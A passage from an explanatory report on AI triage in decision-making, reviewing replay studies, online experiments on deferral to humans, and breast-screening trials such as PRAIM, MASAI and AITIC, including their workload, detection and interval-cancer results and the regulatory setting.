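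Agreement is useful only if the models make different mistakes. In a separate test, Witkowski and colleagues had a small model recheck everything that the strongest of the three, gpt-5-nano, had excluded. In a review of liver disease, this raised recall from 0.963 to 0.989, which would reduce the number of missed studies from 37 to 11 per 1,000 relevant ones. In other reviews, the small model usually repeated gpt-5-nano's errors and recovered only 5% to 26% of the missed studies.

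Much stronger language models were available by the time of this study, so its error rates are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Stronger models could still share blind spots, and a replay on a particular review's records is an easy way to check. The study also treated the earlier human decisions as correct, so when a model rightly excluded a study that a reviewer had kept, the exclusion counted as an error.

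### People may not repeat their old decisions

A router changes which cases reach people. In the Norwegian replay, clearing examinations scored 1 to 5 would leave radiologists with half the examinations and almost all the cancers, so about 12 in every 1,000 examinations they read would show cancer, up from 6. Radiologists who know this might call back more women.

A router with two thresholds also removes the most obvious cancers, so the share of cancers among the examinations left for radiologists may hardly change. In the Dutch data, the rate was 8.6 per 1,000 among the uncertain examinations and 9.8 among the certain ones. But the remaining examinations may be harder to read. The model scored an examination with cancer above one without 96% of the time among the certain examinations and 87% of the time among the uncertain ones. The radiologists originally read these difficult examinations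 mixed in with easy ones. A replay assumes that they would do equally well on an unbroken series of difficult ones, and only experiments with people can test that.

### The outcome may be missing

A screening programme may never learn whether a woman whom radiologists cleared had the disease, just as a bank can't tell whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the machine would have called her back, the replay can check that decision only if she is later diagnosed.

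In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google model on 115,973 mammograms from five UK services. The model found 91.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found. When they also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, it found 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The longer follow-up lowered the model's detection rate, but it also revealed cancers that the model could have caught and the reader had missed.

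Long follow-up introduces its own bias because researchers have to exclude or replace women who never come back. Kelly and colleagues warn that this may remove women who have trouble attending regular screening. The tuberculosis study largely avoided this problem because it included only people who had taken the laboratory test, regardless of how radiologists read their X-rays.

Once a triage system is running, researchers can't replay the cases that the machine decides, because those cases have no recorded human decision. Palomba and colleagues work out what researchers can learn from the remaining data. For example, a social media platform that runs its model on every post can compare the model with moderators on the posts that moderators reviewed, but it can't tell how moderators would have done on the rest.

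If a hospital has only human answers on one side of the threshold and only machine answers on the other, it can compare cases close to the threshold. Suppose doctors are right on 88% of the cases that only just go to them, and the machine is right on 83% of the cases it only just keeps. If nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold, deferring cases near it raises accuracy by about five percentage points. This method, called regression discontinuity, doesn't measure the effect of deferral far from the threshold, and the hospital would need an audit to find the machine's most confident errors.

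### A threshold can fail in a new place or year

Kelly and colleagues also ran their model on current mammograms at two London services without letting it influence any decision. They had set each service's threshold using its own older records, mostly from 2016. In late 2023, the model would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%.

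The model still told cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the scores. The services had newer mammography machines, and human readers had become more selective. After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds using the new data. The model's callback rate fell to 6.7% at the first service but only to 10% at the second, where the first readers' rate was 4.7%.

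This model acted as a second reader and did not choose which cases went to people, but a router's thresholds depend on the same kind of score. The researchers couldn't wait years for cancer outcomes, so they monitored callbacks and aimed to keep the model's callback rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. They could make this comparison only because people were still reading every mammogram.

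## Experiments with people who receive the deferred cases

A replay assumes that people would decide a deferred case as they did before there was a router. Experiments can test this by giving people cases that a machine has deferred and varying what they know about the machine. Most participants so far have been paid online workers, though two of the larger experiments recruited clinicians.

### Who should choose the cases

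Either the AI or the person can decide which of them handles a case. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared the two options using an image classifier, 449 online workers and 100 photographs. The workers chose one of ten labels for each photograph and earned five cents for each right answer. A journal published the work in 2022 as *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*.

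| Arrangement | Participants | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| AI alone | – | 77.0% |
| People choose which photographs to pass to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI chooses which photographs to pass to people | 146 | 87.0% |

The AI deferred to the person whenever its confidence score for a photograph was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. This rule captured most of the possible gain, since perfect routing would have reached about 90% accuracy. It helped even when the person was not very accurate, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

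However, the 87% comes from simulated deferral. Participants in that group labelled all 100 photographs under the same instructions as people working alone, and the researchers later worked out which of their answers the AI would have used. The experiment therefore tests how people route cases, but not how they behave when an AI routes cases to them.

To find out why people routed badly, the researchers asked another 453 workers to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked, a second received advice to keep only the photographs they rated 4, and the software enforced that rule for a third. The rule raised the share of photographs delegated from 13% to about 34%. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with enforcement, which is about what the AI achieved alone.

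Participants followed the advice consistently, so reluctance to use the AI doesn't explain the result. The problem was how they rated their own certainty. On photographs that at least 70% of people could label, certainty rose with accuracy. On harder ones, certainty was not clearly related to accuracy, so people delegated hard photographs almost at random. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability metaknowledge, or knowing what you know.

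In a later experiment with 289 people, feedback made little difference to how often they delegated. About half saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph, and they delegated 12.4% of photographs, compared with 12.0% in the group without feedback. People may also misjudge the AI, since *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that they overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks.

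On the photographs, accuracy was 13 percentage points lower when people chose which cases to hand over than when the AI chose.

### What the person is told

A system that defers a case can tell the person that it has deferred and can show the answer it would have given. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested every combination of these in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Participants judged whether an animal was present in images from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The system deferred about 1% of images, those with AI scores in a range where the AI was less reliable than people.

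Each of 198 online participants judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each combination of messages. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on half of them. The table gives participants' accuracy, with the bottom row calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Not told of the deferral | Told that the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
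| AI's answer shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred the images were difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long anyone spent on an image.

Showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy by about two points. When participants saw the answer without a deferral message, a right answer raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. This imbalance arose because people and the AI found the same images difficult. Without help, people already agreed with the AI on 70% of the images it got right, which left little room for improvement. They agreed with it on only 45% of the images it got wrong, so it could mislead them more often.

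Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a drawback to telling clinicians that a model has deferred. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A patient may have several of these at once, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead.

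The results below cover only the conditions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld, deferral announced | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

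Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction for pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it was not. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. Neither could happen in the Serengeti experiment, where each image needed only one answer. A hospital whose software checks each scan for several diseases should therefore expect its deferrals to work more like those in the clinical experiment.

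Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had. This suggests experience or training could help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the rise. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, with some deliberate mistakes. A real router would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

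### Working on what the machine hands over

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) examined how people perform and feel when a machine selects their work. Each of 196 online participants labelled 20 distorted photographs of everyday objects. A router estimated the AI's and the person's chances of being right. Two groups received photographs that the router had deferred, but only one of them knew it. The third group received photographs drawn at random.

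| | Deferred, and told so | Deferred, not told | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The AI would have labelled only 60% of the deferred photographs correctly. Combining people's answers on those photographs with the AI's answers on the rest gave 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the router deferred about 17% of all photographs.

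Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation improved people's performance, and that greater confidence in their own ability explains part of the improvement. But the groups labelled different photographs. The router picked ones that people tend to get right, so the 17-point difference doesn't show that anyone became better at the task. Participants also rated their confidence after finishing, so they may have felt confident because the photographs had been easy for them.

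The comparison between the two groups that received deferred photographs is more informative, because their photographs came from the same pool. Knowing about the machine made no detectable difference to accuracy or satisfaction, but with roughly 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the three-point difference in the Serengeti study.

### Splitting cases or advising on every case

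An operator could have people decide all the cases with the machine's advice instead of splitting them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

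The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgment even though both relied on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI predicts a 60% chance of it because of the same shadow. If the radiologist counts the prediction as new evidence, they will become too sure. Giving the prediction too little weight only wastes some of its information, but counting the same evidence twice can make a decision worse than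 it would have been without the AI.

The researchers then calculated the best way to divide the work, given these mistakes and the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases would go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few would go to a radiologist with AI advice. No radiologist worked under this arrangement. If radiologists learned to combine the two sources correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI advice. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have urged imaging groups to consider a "division of labor" (*Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, Radiology Business).

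*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) went further and tested such divisions on people. Online participants classified statements as true or false, and GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. The researchers first measured how often people were right after seeing each probability. As in learning to defer, they then left a statement to GPT-4o if the model was more likely to be right than people who had seen its probability.

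Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested the designs in a second round. They planned for 2,000 participants, each assessing eight statements under each design. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

The best design let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability for each. Hiding the probability made no detectable difference. But when people had to decide every statement, seeing the AI's probabilities significantly improved their accuracy. The probabilities helped mainly on statements the AI could have decided alone, because they carried little information when the AI was uncertain.

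People gave too little weight to the AI here as well. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants judged the AI's reliability about right but had too much faith in their own information. People were poor routers in the photograph experiment for a similar reason.

The researchers later repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best design still sent people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than before, but was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If so, accuracy is no longer much of a reason to have untrained people check such statements.

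*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. In nearly all of the systems reviewed, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the average is weak evidence about triage.

When each case goes to either the AI or a person, whatever the other knows about it goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* proposes a third arrangement, in which the person supplies information, such as a patient's account of their symptoms, and a second model combines it with the other data on the case. This could avoid the radiologists' mistakes in weighing evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, though, even an ideal combination of people's assessments with the AI's would have barely improved on the best design. The arrangement would also have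 a machine make the decision, with people supplying evidence for it.

### A different mix of cases

Whether deferred cases are harder for people depends on the router. In the Serengeti records, individual volunteers were right on 96% of all images, while Bondi's participants, when they received no message, were right on 58% of the deferred ones. Some of that gap arose because Bondi's participants were less experienced and the study deliberately used images that the AI often got wrong. In Hemmer's experiment, the deferred photographs were easier for people than the average photograph. Hemmer's router estimated how likely a person was to get each photograph right, while Bondi's used only the AI's score.

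These comparisons show which cases reach people, but they don't test whether a run of hard cases makes someone worse at each one. None of the experiments showed the same case to some people among easy cases and to others among hard ones, which such a test would require. The clinicians in Jabbour's study did rate cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than without AI (1.17), which hints at an effect on how people feel.

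Triage also changes the share of cases that contain what people are looking for. About 30% of the Serengeti images contained an animal, compared with 46% of the deferred ones. This matters because people tend to miss things they rarely find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

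A router that removes mostly normal cases should therefore reduce missed cases and increase false alarms, unless it also removes the obvious positives. The evidence that the share of positives affects judgment is strong, because Evans and colleagues had radiologists read the same mammograms at the very low cancer rate of ordinary screening and at a rate of 50%. The size of the effect under triage is much less certain, because triage in the Norwegian replay would only have doubled the cancer rate.

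Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky argue that people's beliefs change with the set of cases they receive, and that this mattered in their fact-checking task. Most of the theory of learning to defer does not account for such effects.

### Short sessions and lost practice

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and an error cost participants a few cents or nothing.

| Experiment | Who took part | Approximate time | Payment |
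|---|---|---|---|
| Fügener and colleagues, first experiment | Online workers | 58 minutes | $4.45 on average |
| Bondi and colleagues | Online participants | 20 to 30 minutes | £7 |
| Hemmer and colleagues | Online participants | 10 minutes | $1.50 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | 20 minutes | $50 gift card |

Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. A doctor with a real patient might examine a deferred case more carefully, or might be more afraid to disagree with the machine. The quality of online work also varies. When Fügener and colleagues repeated their delegation task in 2021, accuracy fell from 74% in the first experiment to 53%, which they link to the pandemic. Bondi and colleagues had two wildlife experts take their survey. Both did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, but other effects differed, and the researchers don't expect their exact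 pattern to hold for other tasks.

A session this short can't show the loss of practice that months of triage might cause. A radiologist who no longer reads ordinary mammograms may gradually lose the sense of what a normal breast looks like, which also helps in judging doubtful cases. That radiologist might also struggle to take over the ordinary cases if the machine suddenly failed.

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

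This is a warning about reliance on AI, but only indirect evidence about triage. The researchers didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. The doctors also still examined every patient, so any loss of skill came from having help, not from a router taking away their easy cases. Triage could be worse for skill because it removes whole categories of cases, or better because people decide the remaining ones without help. A direct test would have doctors read ordinary cases with known answers before and after a year of triage, and compare their results with those of colleagues who read every case that year.

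## Clinical trials of AI triage in breast screening

The strongest evidence about triage with real patients comes from breast screening, where three large studies gave an AI system increasing authority over who reads a mammogram. Unlike in the replays or the online experiments, the radiologists knew that AI was involved, and their mistakes could harm patients.

| Study | Women | What the AI did | Radiologists reading each low-risk examination |
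|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | 461,818 | Labelled examinations normal and warned about suspicious ones | Two |
| MASAI, Sweden | 105,934 | Chose between one reader and two | One |
| AITIC, Spain | 31,301 | Cleared low-risk examinations | None |

### Double reading and interval cancers

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading therefore takes roughly 2,300 extra readings to find each extra cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

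Even with two readers, screening misses many cancers. The German programme found only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, while others were already visible. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images for 46 interval cancers. They judged 17% to be plain misses, found slight but significant signs in another 22%, and saw no signs in 41%.

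A study of triage needs to count interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because the detection rate leaves out cancers that screening missed. The detection rate can also rise because of overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm and leads to unnecessary treatment. If earlier detection is helping, there should be fewer interval cancers.

### PRAIM: a label and a warning

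*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software came from Vara, which employs some of the researchers. It used two thresholds, as in the retrospective simulation by Leibig and colleagues, but radiologists made every decision.

The software labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The delay was meant to stop radiologists from simply following the software.

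An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewing software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate, or the share of women called back, was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

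Radiologists saw the safety-net alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, which would account for most of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the examinations labelled normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, because Vara's at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This switching moved examinations that were more likely to show cancer into the comparison group. The researchers had not expected it and had to change their analysis plan.

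Because PRAIM did not assign examinations at random, its analysis gave the most weight to those that could easily have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal. This changed the results considerably. Before weighting, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the callback rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). After weighting, the callback rate was lower with AI. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on an imaginary treatment that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could have missed a fairly large bias, and PRAIM's size doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment.

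Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread out of the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

The "normal" label also affected how people worked. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a labelled examination and 30 seconds on one with neither a label nor a warning. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 labelled examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group. The label may have made them less careful, or they may have moved doubtful examinations to their usual viewer. The difference may also be due to chance, since it is based on only 20 and 25 cancers.

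Eisemann and colleagues replayed existing data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the labelled examinations, but they did not test this in practice. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and callbacks would have been 15% lower.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, so nobody could assign the easier examinations to the AI group. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read.

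Readers in the AI group always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking at the images without them. They were instructed to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to change readers' expectations, as in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, so that readers would miss fewer cancers at high scores and raise fewer false alarms at low ones.

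*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added two years of follow-up. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
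| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less work. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which met their standard for "non-inferiority". The estimate was imprecise even with 100,000 women because interval cancers are so rare. The trial therefore didn't establish a reduction, although Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*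 (2026), called the 12% difference clinically relevant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes it as nonsignificant.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but part of it may reflect overdiagnosis. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so extra cancers found at screening raise it whether or not they would ever have caused symptoms. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the total was 420 with AI and 355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The remaining 65 could be cancers that would have caused symptoms more than two years later or never, and some of the difference could be due to chance.

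Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers mattered clinically. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless. However, the largest rise among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help to settle this, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI brought diagnoses forward.

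Despite their instructions, readers called back only 38.9% of the women the AI had placed in the extra-high-risk group. Hernström and colleagues see this as a reason for radiologists to keep the final decision.

The figures from the first 80,000 women show how little one human reading adds when the score is low.

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
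|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, a radiologist would work for about 100 hours to find one cancer among examinations scored 1 to 7. A hospital that needs its radiologists for other work therefore has a reason to leave those examinations unread.

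### AITIC: nobody reads the low-risk examinations

AITIC tested that step at a screening unit in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024, using the same version of Transpara as MASAI. The AI strategy classed every examination with a score of 1 to 7 as normal, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. About 45% of the women had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered image of the breast.

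The trial used a paired design, in which the researchers applied both strategies to every woman's examination. Two radiologists working without AI read all 31,301 examinations, including the 19,917 that the AI strategy cleared. Any cancer they found among the cleared examinations counted as a miss for the AI strategy. In ordinary use, clinics would have to audit a random sample of cleared examinations to find such misses.

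| | AI strategy | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| False alarms | 4.8% | 4.2% |

The AI strategy cut reading workload by 63.6% and was superior in cancer detection. But callbacks rose by a relative 14.8%, above the 5% limit the researchers had set, so the strategy failed the noninferiority test for callbacks. Allegretto reports that the callback rate met the standard for noninferiority, which is inconsistent with an increase almost three times the limit. The strategy called back about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. The share of callbacks that led to a cancer diagnosis stayed at 13%, so the extra callbacks found cancer about as often as the usual ones.

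The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Only double reading found 24 of these, and only the AI strategy found 54. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in examinations that the AI had cleared without a radiologist reading them, and 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with the AI's help.

The count of 11 is a minimum because it includes only cancers that two radiologists could see. Some women with a cleared examination may have had a cancer that showed up later. The paired design also prevents a comparison of the two strategies on interval cancers, because a cancer that only one strategy detects is still diagnosed and so can't appear later as an interval cancer under the other.

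The low-risk groups in the three studies can be compared, although the readers worked under different conditions.

| Study | Low-risk examinations | Cancers radiologists found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM (both groups) | 262,055 | 45 | 1.7 |
| MASAI (first 80,000 women) | 30,464 | 6 | 2.0 |
| AITIC | 19,917 | 11 | 5.5 |

AITIC's higher rate comes almost entirely from tomosynthesis, which accounted for nine of the 11 cancers. Based on the workload reduction for each type of image, the rate was about 2 per 10,000 for ordinary mammograms, as in MASAI, and about 10 per 10,000 for tomosynthesis. Nine cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but a score of 7 may be less safe on tomosynthesis than on an ordinary mammogram.

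### Routing and marks have different effects

All three studies used AI both to route examinations, which determines how many people read each one, and to show readers scores, marks or warnings, which affect what they decide. None of the studies had a group with routing but no marks, which would have separated the two effects directly.

AITIC's paired results can be used to roughly separate the effect of leaving examinations unread from the effect of AI support for readers. Leaving examinations unread lost 11 cancers. Among the examinations that people did read, the AI strategy gained 54 cancers and lost 13, for a net gain of 41 in that group and 30 overall. If radiologists had read only those examinations, without AI, and made the same decisions as in the ordinary double reading, they would have found 187 cancers instead of 198, a loss of 5.6%, which is just over the 5% that the trial allowed.

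The increase in callbacks also came from the examinations that radiologists read with AI, because a woman whose examination the AI clears can't be called back. Routing may have indirectly raised both detection and callbacks, because it increased the rate of known cancers in the examinations radiologists read from 8 to 21 per 1,000. The marks around suspicious areas could also have raised both.

In MASAI, too, removing the second reader from more than 90% of examinations explains the saving in work but can't in itself have found any cancers. The extra detection must have come mainly from the scores and marks. An earlier study at the Córdoba unit supports this. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023), radiologists had AI support but still double-read every examination. According to Hernström and colleagues,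 detection on ordinary mammograms was 8.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years, and callbacks rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The comparison with past patients is weaker than a randomised one, but detection rose about as much as it did for women of the same age in MASAI, even though the Córdoba study didn't use AI to route examinations.

A hospital that wants to find more cancers could use the AI's marks and keep both readers. Routing mainly saves labour, and its safety depends partly on how well radiologists use the AI on the cases they still read.

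### Objections and replies

Miranda Gómez pointed out that MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers accept these limits, although Lång and colleagues expect differences between radiologists to matter more than differences between technical systems. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone, which might have favoured the AI group, but the researchers reply that just one of the 16 radiologists had less experience than that.

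Another limitation is that in this part of Sweden, the second reader in the comparison group sees the first reader's assessment, whereas readers in Germany work independently. Two independent readers might catch more cancers, so MASAI's advantage over double reading might be smaller in countries like Germany.

The software has also changed since the trials. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which MASAI and AITIC used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian records. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. An update might therefore send more of the cancers that readers already find to two readers, without helping much with those they miss. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could test new versions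 against the known outcomes.

The way radiologists use AI may also change over time. In MASAI, the increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the 20% increase was not statistically significant, so the apparent improvement may be noise. Lång and colleagues also warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI over time.

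### Unread mammograms and the regulators

Until recently, professional advice assumed that a radiologist would look at every mammogram. In August 2025, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues set out the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations in *ESR Essentials*. They thought AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but called it an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may always overrule, which is possible only if a radiologist sees the mammogram. They cited the lack of evidence on long-term outcomes and asked for close monitoring of any system in use.

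In September 2026, Vara received a CE mark, which allows a company to sell a product in the EU, for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, describes the certification as the first of its kind, and Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that it covers 32 European countries.

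A CE mark allows a device to be sold, but screening programmes don't have to use it and still follow their own rules. When Eisemann and colleagues published PRAIM in January 2025, a binding national guideline required two radiologists to read every mammogram in the German programme. PRAIM tested Vara's software as it was between 2021 and 2023, and radiologists read every mammogram. Of the three studies, only AITIC tested leaving mammograms unread by radiologists, and it used another company's software.

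According to the information site DenseBreast-info, a radiologist always makes the final interpretation in the United States, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. Lång and colleagues saw a practical advantage in leaving the final decision to radiologists, since this met existing legal requirements. The AITIC researchers, whose design did not always leave that decision to radiologists, called for further study of the legal and safety questions.

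England is testing a more cautious arrangement, in which software replaces the second reader of each mammogram. The £10 million trial, EDITH, launched in November 2026 and is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will run at 30 sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026), and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed in December that recruitment had begun. Eisemann and colleagues report that an earlier Swedish study of this arrangement, ScreenTrustCAD, detected 4% more cancers and led to 4% fewer callbacks than reading by two radiologists. One radiologist will still read every mammogram in EDITH, so the trial won't test screening by software alone.

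## Audits and appeals of cases the machine decided alone

Outside a trial like AITIC, no radiologist would read the examinations that the AI clears, and most of its errors there would stay hidden.

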